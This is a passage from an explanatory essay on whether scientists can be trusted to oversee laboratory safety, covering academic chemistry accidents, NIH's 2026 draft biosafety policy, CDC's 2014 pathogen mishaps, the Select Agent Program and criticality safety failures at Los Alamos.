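The difference between the two groups could still be real, most obviously because checking prevents accidents, but there are other possible explanations. A researcher who has just watched a colleague get burned is likely to decide that the professor never cared about safety, in which case the accident caused the answer. Large groups may get less of their professor's attention and also have more witnesses, so one explosion in a group of twelve can lead a dozen people to report an injury. Other errors would make checking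 look less effective than it is. If professors start checking after an accident, their laboratories will look dangerous because of earlier injuries. Schröder described the relationship as very strong but "not necessarily causal".

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record how closely professors supervise, then count later accidents using inspectors or medical records instead of people's memories. Randomly assigning some laboratories to regular checks would be better still. Ménard and Trant found that studies of safety programmes rarely had even a comparison group.

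Even if checking does cut injuries by half, that would not support the claim that scientists make especially careful leaders, because scientists ran the laboratories in both groups. The professors who checked and those who didn't had similar training and belonged to the same scientific tradition. The study also found that in some cases a laboratory supervisor who kept watch had the same good effect as a faculty member, so it may not matter much whether the person who checks also leads the research.

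### Sheharbano Sangji

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was transferring a chemical that ignites on contact with air. It spilled and set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns three weeks later.

Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, knew that the woman who died had little experience of working independently, and he told investigators that he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. She was supposed to ask a postdoctoral researcher for help, but the postdoc could not remember afterwards what he had told her, according to NIGMS's *Developing a Culture of Safety in Biomedical Research Training*. The postdoc also said that he did not follow the manufacturer's safety instructions himself and did not think he had ever read them.

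The university's safety officers knew that researchers often worked without protective equipment, but university policy did not officially require it, and the officers had no power to penalize anyone for not wearing it. In the 14 months before Sangji's death, students in other UCLA research groups suffered burns and facial cuts in two similar accidents. The university failed to report either accident to the state's workplace safety agency. Ménard and Trant, who recount these failures, stress that the same failures could have occurred at many other institutions.

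The state agency investigated, fined the university and produced a 95-page report. Prosecutors then charged Harran with felonies, and UCLA spent $4.5 million defending him. After several years the two sides settled without a trial, and prosecutors dropped the felony charges. Harran did community service, paid $10,000 and could still apply for federal grants, Undark reported. Every penalty came from outside the university and the profession. Two years later the American Association for the Advancement of Science named Harran a fellow, but withdrew the honour when some chemists objected.

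After Sangji's death, UCLA increased inspections, improved training and gave lab coats and goggles to thousands of researchers. It also set up the research centre that commissioned the 2012 survey, which is some of the best evidence about unsafe academic laboratories.

### Three more accidents

A similar accident happened at the University of Hawaii in March 2016, a few years after those reforms began. Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, was preparing a mixture of gases including hydrogen and oxygen, as she did every day, when static electricity set it off. The explosion destroyed her lower right arm. Nobody had grounded the tank, although its manufacturer recommended this. The state's safety agency had already noted unresolved problems, and it fined the university after the accident.

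Ekins-Coward had worked there for six uneventful months, or about 1,000 hours. If a procedure causes one serious accident in every 100,000 hours, a researcher has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 hours unharmed. If the procedure is ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 90%. Scientists therefore learn little from direct experience about the rare accidents that matter most, however closely they observe their own work. Only records from many laboratories could show how likely those accidents are, and nobody collects such records.

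The victims of the other two accidents were students. In 2010 Preston Brown, a graduate student at Texas Tech University, lost three fingers and damaged his eyes when a compound he was stirring exploded. Investigators found that poor communication had let him make an unsafe amount of it. In 2011 Michele Dufault, a Yale undergraduate, died when a machine caught her hair while she worked on her senior project. The university allowed students to use the machine alone.

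As at UCLA and Hawaii, someone had pointed out safety problems in these laboratories before the accidents. But because Brown and Dufault were students, neither university received a penalty under workplace safety law. Federal inspectors went to Yale because the same conditions might endanger employees, but they could only list the problems they found. After the Texas Tech explosion, the Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the project, made safety a condition of its funding.

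In these four cases, safety staff, inspectors or junior colleagues often knew about a problem, while the professor or the university had the power to fix it and little to lose by waiting. The cases do not show how common such accidents are, because journalists and investigators pick out the severe ones.

### Why safety staff struggle to direct professors

Banholzer, who later became a research professor of chemical engineering, told Undark that at Dow he would shut down a laboratory that was running unsafely. A safety officer at UCLA in 2008 who saw the same danger would not have had the authority to do so.

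A principal investigator with large grants has leverage over the university. Universities add 20% to 85% to a grant to cover their own costs, so they lose money when a successful professor leaves, and other universities would gladly hire that professor. The Chemical Safety Board compared a professor's laboratory to a feudal "fief" whose head answers to deans and department chairs only in name. Kaufman said that to enforce its rules, a university would have to be willing to lose a Nobel laureate with a $100 million grant.

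Incentives inside the laboratory also discourage caution. Professors win promotion by publishing, and safety training takes time away from collecting data. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) lists pressure to produce results, academic hierarchy, and the influence of funders, journals and competitors among the factors that affect safety in these laboratories. In the 2012 survey, researchers most often named "time and hassle" and apathy as the barriers to improving safety. Nearly a quarter of the respondents in Schröder's analysis thought that safety rules impeded scientific discovery.

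Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied one attempt to give a university more control over its laboratories. The university took five years to introduce a system under which inspection teams visited laboratories, researchers completed safety courses, and each principal investigator's laboratory was entered in a database. Ménard and Trant, who summarize the study, group it with others that did not measure accidents, so it cannot show whether the system made anyone safer. But the steps were so basic that they suggest the university had little control beforehand. A factory manager would normally start with a list of workplaces and the people responsible for them.

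Professors' argument for keeping control applies best to experiments that nobody has done before, which a general rule may not fit. They often regard safety officers as interlopers who lack practical experience of the research, and sometimes they must be right. But two of the worst accidents, Sangji's and Ekins-Coward's, happened during routine handling of well-known hazards, and the manufacturer's instructions covered both.

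Penalties might change the incentives, but universities and funders have seldom used them for chemical accidents. Ménard and Trant knew of no principal investigator who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record. Biology has been a little stricter. Martin Cline lost several grants for breaking NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, though he had broken them deliberately.

### What NIH's draft policy would change

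NIH now proposes to replace those rules, which grew out of the Asilomar meeting. It published a draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. The table compares some of the draft's main provisions with the current rules, using a summary from NIH (2026) and an account by the research training company CITI Program (2026).

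| Subject | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biomedical laboratory work with pathogens, toxins or genetically modified organisms that may endanger human health |
| Low-risk projects | The institution's biosafety committee must review them | One or more committee members may approve certain kinds on the committee's behalf |
| Serious incidents | Immediate notice of certain exposures, and 30 days for other significant problems | Notice within 24 hours, and a full report within 30 days |
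| Access to reports | Through a freedom-of-information request | On the institution's public website |

NIH's guidelines cover joined or synthetic genes because the biologists at Asilomar were worried about altered organisms. A group that grows an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them, even if the pathogen is far more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with one added gene. The draft would close this gap by covering both kinds of work, including research NIH does not fund if it takes place at an institution that receives any NIH money.

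Biosafety committees would gain more formal responsibility. They would assess each project's risks themselves, set the containment level, monitor the work and approve it for no more than three years at a time. NIH would have to approve each institution's written assurance that it follows the policy. Institutions working at biosafety level 3 or 4 would have to appoint a biological safety officer.

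But the committees would not become much more independent. The draft keeps the existing minimum of two members from outside the institution, so the investigator's colleagues could still fill the other seats. The draft would also let a committee approve a lower containment level for projects with organisms in the second of NIH's four risk groups. NIH currently must approve any reduction in containment, but under the draft it would rule only on first requests involving the two most dangerous groups.

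The biggest change would be that institutions had to post a report of every incident, including minor ones that they no longer had to send to NIH. They have had to post their committees' minutes since June 2025, according to NIH, but for now people have to request incident reports to read them. On the draft form in NIH (2026), institutions would give the cause of the accident, what training the people involved had received and when, and whether anyone departed from the approved procedures. They would name only the principal investigator.

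With such records, a funder or a prospective student could see that the same professor's laboratory had reported four needle injuries in a year. This would create the kind of personal consequence that Kaufman and others found missing, but it would also give the professor a reason to prefer that a fifth injury go unreported. In the 2012 survey, more than a quarter of junior researchers had kept an injury from their supervisor, even though a report would not have put the supervisor's name on a public website. A graduate student who needs a good reference might well decide not to report a small puncture in a glove.

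NIH has partly anticipated this. The draft would set up a national centre to analyse biosafety data and would encourage institutions to send it confidential reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless an infection or a release into the environment had occurred. The reports could build a shared record that no single laboratory could compile from its own experience. But an institution can only report a near miss if someone in the laboratory tells it, and a promise that protects the university from NIH may not reassure a student who is mainly worried about the professor.

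The policy would also leave out accidents like Sangji's. It covers biological hazards, and she was working with a chemical.

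## Federal biological laboratories that oversaw themselves

University safety officers often lack the power to overrule a professor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had more control over its researchers because it employed them directly. Physicians and scientists led the agency, and with NIH it published the biosafety manual that other laboratories follow. It also helped run the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms and toxins. If expert leadership were enough to make such work safe, CDC's laboratories should have been among the safest in the country.

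### Three mistakes at CDC in 2014

In June 2014, researchers in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory were testing a faster way to detect anthrax. They believed they had killed the bacteria in their samples, so they sent them to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a test plate that should have stayed clear. CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, then concluded that only about half could have been exposed to live anthrax. Nobody fell ill, and later experiments suggested that the bacteria in the samples had probably been dead.

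In *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, CDC attributed the accident mainly to the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff. The researchers had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked, and they did not know enough of the published research on anthrax. They were specialists in bioterrorism, so their mistakes are some evidence against the premise that scientists see the dangers of their own work early.

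The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two others in 2006. Thomas Frieden, the physician who directed CDC, admitted in his testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, that the agency had corrected individual mistakes over the years without dealing with the pattern. Decades earlier, Forney, Bennett and colleagues (1977) had noted in *Report on Biosafety at the Center for Disease Control* that people in some of the agency's chemistry laboratories feared infection from specimens they received for analysis. The staff who took the antibiotics in 2014 had also relied on colleagues elsewhere in the building to send them safe material.

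The second mistake took longer to come out. Early in 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to a laboratory at the Department of Agriculture. The recipients discovered the contamination in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. CDC (2014) found that a scientist had not followed established practice, the team had no approved protocol for the work, and staff did not properly understand the reporting rules. Both laboratories happened to have the right containment for H5N1, so the error probably endangered nobody.

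Frieden responded to the two incidents by stopping all transfers of biological material out of CDC's high-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4). He allowed each laboratory to resume only after a review, and said he was overseeing the reforms himself. This was real restraint, since it interrupted work across the agency. But in December, after five months of the director's attention, staff made another mistake of the kind he was trying to stop. They moved material that may have contained live Ebola virus from a level 4 laboratory to a level 2 laboratory, where a technician worked with it. The technician stayed healthy. Frieden said he was "troubled" (Schneider, 2015, *Takeaways from the CDC safety report*).

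### What the outside panel found

In July 2014 CDC appointed 11 outside experts to examine its laboratories. They visited, interviewed staff and ran a survey. *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015) presents their findings, dated 13 January 2015. The experts called leaders' commitment to safety "inconsistent and insufficient at multiple levels" and found that many staff thought of safety as separate from the agency's real work. Most training was online. Some groups assessed the risks of an experiment in their own way, and others did not assess them at all. CDC's biosafety committee reviewed only recombinant DNA research, not work with unmodified pathogens.

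People working at biosafety levels 3 and 4, who had the most to fear from an accident, gave the most negative survey answers. The panel also found that many scientists had little or no contact with the safety office, which they saw as a compliance department without much laboratory expertise.

A significant share of staff worried about what would happen to them or to CDC if they reported an accident. Kenneth Berns, who chaired the panel, explained in Scientific American's *Why the CDC Was Blasted over Lab Safety Violations* that people feared a report could shut down their laboratory and affect everyone who worked there. The scientists the panel interviewed about the H5N1 contamination were concerned about having broken the select agent rules, but none mentioned a similar concern about biosafety.

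Frieden had promised Congress "appropriate personnel action" against people who contributed to the incidents, could have prevented them, or failed to report them properly. The panel wanted staff to face personal consequences only for failing to report. The difference matters because an employee who has had an accident can report it or hope nobody finds out. Suppose the penalty is 10 for an accident and another 20 for hiding one, and the agency discovers one in five hidden accidents. An employee who reports the accident receives a penalty of 10, while one who hides it receives an average of only 6, a fifth of 30. If the agency punishes only concealment, an employee who reports receives no penalty and one who hides the accident receives an average of 4.

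The panel's rule could not remove every reason to keep quiet, because staff also feared that inspectors would close the laboratory, and their own managers could not guarantee that this wouldn't happen.

Joseph Kanabrocki, the panel's co-chair, thought repeated reorganizations had broken up a safety oversight system that was once more unified. He also blamed the pressure to produce answers quickly in a health emergency. At CDC, a sincere wish to protect the public may have overridden scientists' caution, while people who argue for trusting scientists usually see money and ambition as the threats to it.

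### The follow-up a year later

The panel returned in 2015 and interviewed more than 50 leaders and researchers. Its second report, which CDC released in January 2016, was more favorable to the agency's leaders. The director and his senior staff were "clearly engaged and committed" to safety, according to The Washington Post's *Expert panel finds CDC remains weak on lab safety despite some progress* (2016). CDC had appointed a scientist, Steve Monroe, to lead laboratory safety and report directly to Frieden, and Congress had provided $13 million for safety and training.

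But staff, especially contractors, were still afraid of retribution if they reported accidents. Too few people had answered a second survey, and some thought the reforms were largely paperwork, according to Government Executive's *CDC Makes Modest Progress in Improving Lab Safety*. The panel also recommended a database of which pathogens each of CDC's 153 laboratories was studying, and where, which would have made the agency's riskiest work far easier to check.

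This is some of the most direct evidence on the fourth premise, that a leader's restraint reaches daily practice. CDC had a committed scientist in charge, more money and much public attention, yet after more than a year many of its staff still did not feel safe reporting a mistake. The panel held its interviews only months after Monroe's post was created, or in some cases before he took it up, so it could not judge what he later achieved.

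### The smallpox vials on the NIH campus

In July 2014, NIH discovered decades-old vials of smallpox on its campus, in a storage room belonging to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory. No infection resulted, but the vials had gone unnoticed for decades. According to CDC, every federal agency with laboratories then paused its work with dangerous agents to check what it had in storage.

The same outside panel reviewed NIH in early 2015, and its *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director, CDC* (2015) called NIH's safety programme a model for other institutions. Staff had reported the smallpox promptly, and NIH's director had ordered a halt while extra workers searched every freezer, refrigerator and cold room on the campus. People at all levels told the panel they were comfortable reporting incidents. Everyone needed safety training to get a campus identity card, and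 one central office assigned safety specialists to each institute.

Scientists led both NIH and CDC, so their leaders' training cannot explain why NIH impressed the panel and CDC did not. The central safety office is a more likely explanation. But the comparison is not quite fair to CDC, because the panel had surveyed CDC's staff but relied on interviews and a four-day visit at NIH. People may be franker in a survey than in front of visitors, and the panel suggested that NIH conduct a survey too. Even at NIH, laboratory managers wanted help with the occasional principal investigator who did not support basic precautions such as lab coats.

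The FDA was slower to change. It had promised a safety office, but in May 2016 a House committee complained that the agency had not asked Congress for a budget or decided on staffing, according to FDAnews' *House Committee Calls on FDA to Improve Laboratory Safety* (2016). The office opened in 2017. Three years later, officials still disagreed about what the office was supposed to do, and its staff could not inspect a laboratory without warning, HSToday reported. In *Laboratory Safety*, the congressional auditor GAO concluded that the programme did not meet the main requirements for effective oversight.

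### The Army's anthrax shipments

In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that an Army laboratory had been sending live anthrax by mistake. Nearly 200 laboratories around the world had received it over 12 years. The Army laboratory was under military command, so the case helps test whether CDC failed *because* scientists led it.

The table compares the Army's mistake with those at the civilian agencies and with one by a private laboratory. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) reports that the private laboratory repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a government training centre.

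| Who ran the laboratory | What happened | Who discovered it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Staff moved possibly live anthrax to less secure laboratories | A CDC scientist | About a week |
| CDC | Staff shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 | The recipients | About two months |
| FDA | Staff lost track of smallpox vials | NIH | Decades |
| The Army | Staff shipped live anthrax | The Department of Defense | 12 years |
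| A private company | Staff shipped toxic ricin | The Department of Homeland Security | About five years |

None of these mistakes is known to have made anyone ill. In the two anthrax cases, people under quite different leadership made much the same error, treating a sample as safe without adequate proof. That is good evidence that scientific leadership neither caused the error nor prevents it. CDC found its mistake far sooner than the Army found its own, but a single accident at each is not enough to show which was generally more careful. Scientists and technicians did the laboratory work in both places, so the comparison tests only the effect of who was in command.

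Leaders, whether or not they were scientists, could not act on problems they never heard about. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) covered eight federal departments that owned high-containment laboratories. At five of them, senior officials did not routinely receive inspection results, and at four they did not routinely receive accident reports. Usually no rule required anyone to send officials this information.

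Most departments have since fixed this. The Department of Agriculture now requires laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two business days. But the Department of Defense declined to send its top officials inspection results for laboratories outside the Select Agent Program. Those results go to the laboratory's own commander or director, who is much like a professor judging the safety of his or her own group.

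### CDC's two roles

The Select Agent Program began after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order in the 1990s. Congress expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. By the end of 2016 it oversaw 276 laboratories, and anyone who wanted to work with a listed organism or toxin had to register, pass a security check and accept inspections. CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture, each ran one of the program's two parts.

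Both agencies also had laboratories that the programme regulated. GAO therefore concluded in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. CDC had moved its inspectors in 2003 to an office that had no registered laboratories, but the head of that office still reported to CDC's director, who was also responsible for CDC's laboratories. As director in 2014, Frieden was ultimately in charge of both the scientists who had mishandled anthrax and many of the country's inspectors.

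The agencies addressed this conflict of interest mainly by inspecting each other. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS provided the lead inspector for CDC's laboratories, although CDC inspectors still took part because they knew more about human diseases. APHIS investigated the anthrax incident for two weeks and backed CDC's earlier decision to close the laboratory. It also investigated the H5N1 contamination, even though the laboratory that received the virus belonged to APHIS's own parent department.

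In March 2015 CDC and APHIS agreed that CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's laboratories. APHIS still led at least three of these inspections that year, including one of a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. Even when the agencies do inspect each other's laboratories, both have a reason to be lenient, because each knows that the other will soon be inspecting its own.

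Programme officials had a serious argument for keeping the inspectors at CDC and APHIS. Inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists about techniques or equipment they did not recognize, while a separate agency would have to find that knowledge elsewhere. Expertise was already short. CDC had 7 vacancies among its 51 inspector positions, and APHIS had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems. But Britain has put oversight of its pathogen laboratories under an independent health and safety agency, so separation is at least feasible.

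Inspectors from a fully independent agency could also have missed the anthrax mistakes if they had used the programme's checklist. Because the programme grew out of fears of terrorism, its inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking records, including whether "Rob" in one document was the registered "Robert" in another. They did not verify that a laboratory's procedures worked, which the programme considered the laboratory's own job. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003, but accidents kept happening. In January 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods for making samples safe were effective.

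### What became of the audit

GAO made 11 recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented, according to its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) page. In December 2017 CDC and APHIS adopted a joint procedure so that neither would lead inspections of its own laboratories. They hired outside reviewers, who made eight further recommendations on independence in March 2019. By September 2020 APHIS had changed its reporting lines, and a programme official said an independent board would regularly assess the risks of the arrangement.

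The reforms made the conflict of interest easier to manage but did not remove it. GAO had never asked the government to move the programme out of the two agencies. It had asked the agencies to assess and manage the risks of their structure, so they could follow every recommendation and still not meet GAO's own standard of structural separation.

A more recent GAO audit examined the health and agriculture departments, which contain the two agencies that oversee biosecurity in other laboratories. From 2022 to 2025 the departments sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment without assessing whether buyers might use it to make weapons, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Auditors using false identities obtained four pieces that experts considered a risk.

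### The closure at Fort Detrick

NIH's Integrated Research Facility, on an Army base at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies diseases such as Ebola at biosafety level 4. The health department halted its research on 29 April 2025. According to TheBlaze, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that a contractor had risked an outbreak over a personal dispute with a colleague in early March, and that Bhattacharya himself had not learned of it until weeks later. An unnamed source told Fox News that the facility had repeated safety incidents before that.

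If Bhattacharya's account is right, halting the work was reasonable, and the delay in telling him is another case of leaders learning about problems late. But Gizmodo pointed out that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised before taking office to try to shut down infectious disease research at NIH. Someone who wanted to end the research for other reasons would also have welcomed a safety incident.

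The facility's status was still unclear almost a year later. In a letter of 18 March 2026, released by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), three members of Congress who represent the Fort Detrick area asked when the department had officially lifted the halt, how much work had resumed and what the FBI had found. NIH had moved the facility to another division, and WFMD, a local radio station, described it that month as largely inactive. By contrast, after the 2014 accidents CDC published its own findings and those of its critics, so outsiders could judge whether closing the anthrax laboratory was justified.

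Relations between federal officials and scientists have since worsened. *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, July 2026) reported that officials had charged two virologists with breaking import rules by carrying samples back from a disease outbreak in Africa. Other scientists said the samples were inactivated and harmless, and called the arrests harassment. Officials have good reason not to take a scientist's word that a sample is inactive, since CDC and the Army have both mistaken live samples for inactive ones. But researchers who expect to be prosecuted for a mistake have even more reason to hide one than the CDC staff who feared for their laboratory in 2014.

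## Los Alamos under university and corporate management

CDC and the Army differ in their laboratories as well as their leaders. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists built the first atomic bombs, allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The University of California ran it alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium controlled by private companies took over. A third operator replaced the consortium in 2018. Under all three, staff handled plutonium for nuclear weapons, and the federal government paid for the work.

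The test is flawed because the university was part of all three operators. The laboratory's director in the consortium's last years, Charles McMillan, was also a nuclear physicist. The 2006 change can therefore show what happens when companies gain control of an institution full of scientists and offer its managers more money for production, but not what happens when scientists leave.

### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

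Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and cause a criticality accident. The physicist Harry Daghlian died of one in September 1945. He had been stacking bricks by hand around a piece of plutonium, and the bricks reflected neutrons back into the metal. A radiation meter showed that he was close to a chain reaction, but as he pulled the last brick away he dropped it. The following May, Louis Slotin did a similar experiment in front of seven other scientists. He was lowering half of a metal shell over a plutonium core, with only the tip of a screwdriver keeping the shell from closing, when the screwdriver slipped. Slotin quickly separated the pieces, which prevented a worse accident, but he died nine days later.

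Physicists at Los Alamos called this work "tickling the dragon's tail", according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organization. They clearly knew it was dangerous. Slotin also had strong reasons for caution, because he was risking his own life and a colleague had died eight months earlier. The two deaths are good evidence against the premise that scientists act on the dangers they see.

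After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand. That change did not cover ordinary plutonium processing, and in 1958 the chemist Cecil Kelley died after plutonium residue became too concentrated in a vat he was stirring. Specialists from Los Alamos and Russia later studied 60 criticality accidents and concluded that human error was the main cause of every one.

### The 2004 shutdown

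On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all of the laboratory's work. A laser had partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection, and two computer disks with classified information were missing. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), Los Alamos officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover it up. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year before the shutdown.

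Nanos told the staff that "this willful flouting of the rules must stop" and that he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004) reported that some employees had put stickers on their cars that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone". Managers took the stickers as proof that scientists treated the rules as a joke, while the employees thought managers cared more about rules than research.

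The missing disks had never existed. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without taking an inventory, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, and Nanos fired them both. No secrets had been lost, and he had shut down the laboratory partly because of a clerical error. But the employees had also falsified a security record, the kind of conduct he had been complaining about.

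Low-risk work resumed within about a month, and most of the riskiest work resumed between October and February. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees nuclear weapons work for the Energy Department, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO thought neither figure was accurate because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time.

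GAO explained the gap with an imaginary unit that has labour costs of $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the unit's last activity restarted. The laboratory also left out many of its administrative costs.

Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns and required staff to fix 430 of them before the affected work could resume. GAO also described a long-standing attitude at Los Alamos that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, so Nanos was responding to a real problem, though he may have overreacted.

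Los Alamos had also treated some of its internal critics badly. Glenn Walp, a former police chief who ran its security, lost his job after uncovering financial fraud and later received a $930,000 settlement. Chuck Montano, an auditor, said managers took away his duties after he found that up to 35% of employees were not following purchasing rules. These cases concerned money, but they would also have discouraged people from reporting safety problems.

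The University of California also ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had avoided the kind of security lapses that made national news. People who knew both laboratories told the Los Angeles Times that Los Alamos was more isolated and that New Mexico's politicians protected it. A local campaign group kept suing Livermore, and even the university's vice president for laboratory management thought the group had done Livermore some good. The two laboratories had developed different habits under the same university, so its leadership can't fully explain either laboratory's habits.

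### Holian's defence

Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, checked whether its scientists were as reckless as Nanos said. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004), he compared injury and illness rates and found that from 2000 on, Los Alamos had the best record among comparable Energy Department laboratories.

Holian (2005) gave more detail the next year in a reply to critics in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*. His rate was the number of injuries needing medical attention per 100 person-years of work, and it included contractors, maintenance staff and construction workers. He reported that it fell at Los Alamos from 5.6 in 1997 to 1.9 in 2003. At the end of 2003 it was 2.3 at Oak Ridge, 3.2 at Sandia and 3.3 at Livermore, the other major weapons laboratories. Unlike the claim that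 academic laboratories are 11 times as dangerous, this comparison uses one definition of an injury at sites that do similar work.

Lee McAtee, who headed health and safety at Los Alamos, was less impressed. In *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005), he pointed out that the department's 27 research contractors averaged 1.7, slightly better than Los Alamos's 1.9. He also said that the laboratory's rate had reached 1.5 in 2001 and then got worse. Holian's figure for 2001 was 1.8, so the two men may have been counting different groups of workers. They could both be right, since Los Alamos could be safer than the other weapons laboratories but no safer than the average research contractor. Most research contractors don't make plutonium parts.

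They also disagreed about whether the shutdown was justified, and Holian had a statistic that counted against Nanos. The injury rate was 2.0 for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September. The second figure includes the first six months, so it understates the change. If people worked about the same number of hours in each quarter, the rate for July to September was about 3.5. In a laboratory of 10,000 people, that would mean about 88 injuries in three months instead of the usual 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

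Holian blamed the stress of rushing to meet deadlines under a director who had threatened to close the laboratory over any further infraction. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Thousands of employees had left their normal work to search for the disks, and people doing unfamiliar jobs may get hurt more often. Staff who had just heard a great deal about safety may also have reported small injuries they would once have ignored. But the threat of closure gave them a reason to keep quiet, and if they did, the true rise was even larger. The overall rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

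### Why injury rates miss the worst accidents

The injury rate rose while most of the laboratory's riskiest work was suspended, so the rate can't have mainly reflected the danger of that work. Most injuries at a large site come from falls, tools and lifting, and a laboratory can prevent them without getting any better at controlling plutonium.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 workers and 200 injuries a year, a rate of 2.0 per 100 workers. Each year, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a criticality accident that harms three people. If its plutonium controls weaken until that chance is 1 in 50, twenty times higher, the expected number of injuries rises by about 0.06 a year, and the rate rises from 2.0 to about 2.0006. Nobody could detect that change in the injury rate, because random variation moves the rate by about 0.14 in a typical year.

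The record of Holian's own laboratory contradicts his argument that injury statistics reflect the care people take in their jobs generally. At the end of 2003 Los Alamos had the lowest injury rate of the four weapons laboratories, which by his argument would be some evidence that it worked safely with plutonium. But in 2005 its programme for preventing criticality accidents failed to meet many of the nuclear industry's standards, according to a later Energy Department report that the Center for Public Integrity quotes. "We couldn't prove we were safe," said Doug Bowen, a nuclear engineer on the criticality safety staff at the time. The shutdown had produced thousands of findings but had not fixed the problem most likely to kill several people at once.

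Auditors therefore need other measures of this kind of risk, such as how many qualified specialists a laboratory employs and how often workers exceed the limits on plutonium. Those measures looked bad at Los Alamos before any company took charge. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) also counts 16 accidents serious enough to investigate in fiscal years 2003 to 2005, some of which exposed people to radiation. The Energy Department opened the contract to competition because of concerns about the university's management.

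### The consortium and the plutonium rods

In 2006 the university became a junior partner in a consortium with Bechtel and two other companies. The Energy Department offered the consortium millions of dollars for meeting deadlines to design weapons and build components. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied American weapons scientists since the 1980s, thought the change made the laboratory worse. SAGE Publications' *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) summarizes his argument that the management fee rose tenfold and that scientists were discouraged from raising concerns that could affect managers' bonuses. He thought officials had mistaken a structural problem for one of arrogant scientists.

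The department also offered a bonus for meeting basic criticality safety standards, which Bowen thought the operator should have met without extra pay. The consortium promised to meet them in 2007. That September, members of a federal safety board inspected the plutonium vaults and found much more material than the inventories showed. The laboratory closed the building for a month and said it had set up a committee to fix its criticality problems. When the Energy Department checked in 2010, it found no record that the committee had ever met.

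On 11 August 2011, technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph that they hoped would please their bosses. They ignored a sign and exceeded the limit for that workspace by about 25%. A few more rods nearby would have set off a chain reaction, according to the Center. A supervisor returned from lunch, saw the rods and told a technician to move them apart. This was dangerous because the water in a person's body reflects and slows neutrons, so reaching in can start a chain reaction. The rules required everyone to leave, but a more senior official let other people in the room keep working.

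This near miss injured no one, so it did not add to the injury rate. Bowen, by then the laboratory's leading criticality expert, learned of it only about 90 minutes after the supervisor discovered it. He said that senior managers had delayed calling in the experts because they didn't want the story in the newspapers.

Within about 18 months, 12 of the 14 criticality safety staff had left. Bowen said an official from one of the companies repeatedly told him that the laboratory didn't need a criticality safety programme, and that the company could make more money by replacing the team with its own employees. Neither the official nor the company answered the Center's questions. Bowen had his own quarrel with the managers, but a group of government experts reached a similar conclusion in April 2012, reporting that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

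### The plutonium shutdown of 2013

In mid-2013 four federal safety experts told Neile Miller, the acting head of NNSA, that Los Alamos did not have enough people who knew how to prevent a criticality accident. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), the laboratory had only one qualified criticality safety engineer left, a junior one. Miller called McMillan and recommended that he stop the plutonium work. McMillan was reluctant because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while operating, but he agreed and closed the facility within a day.

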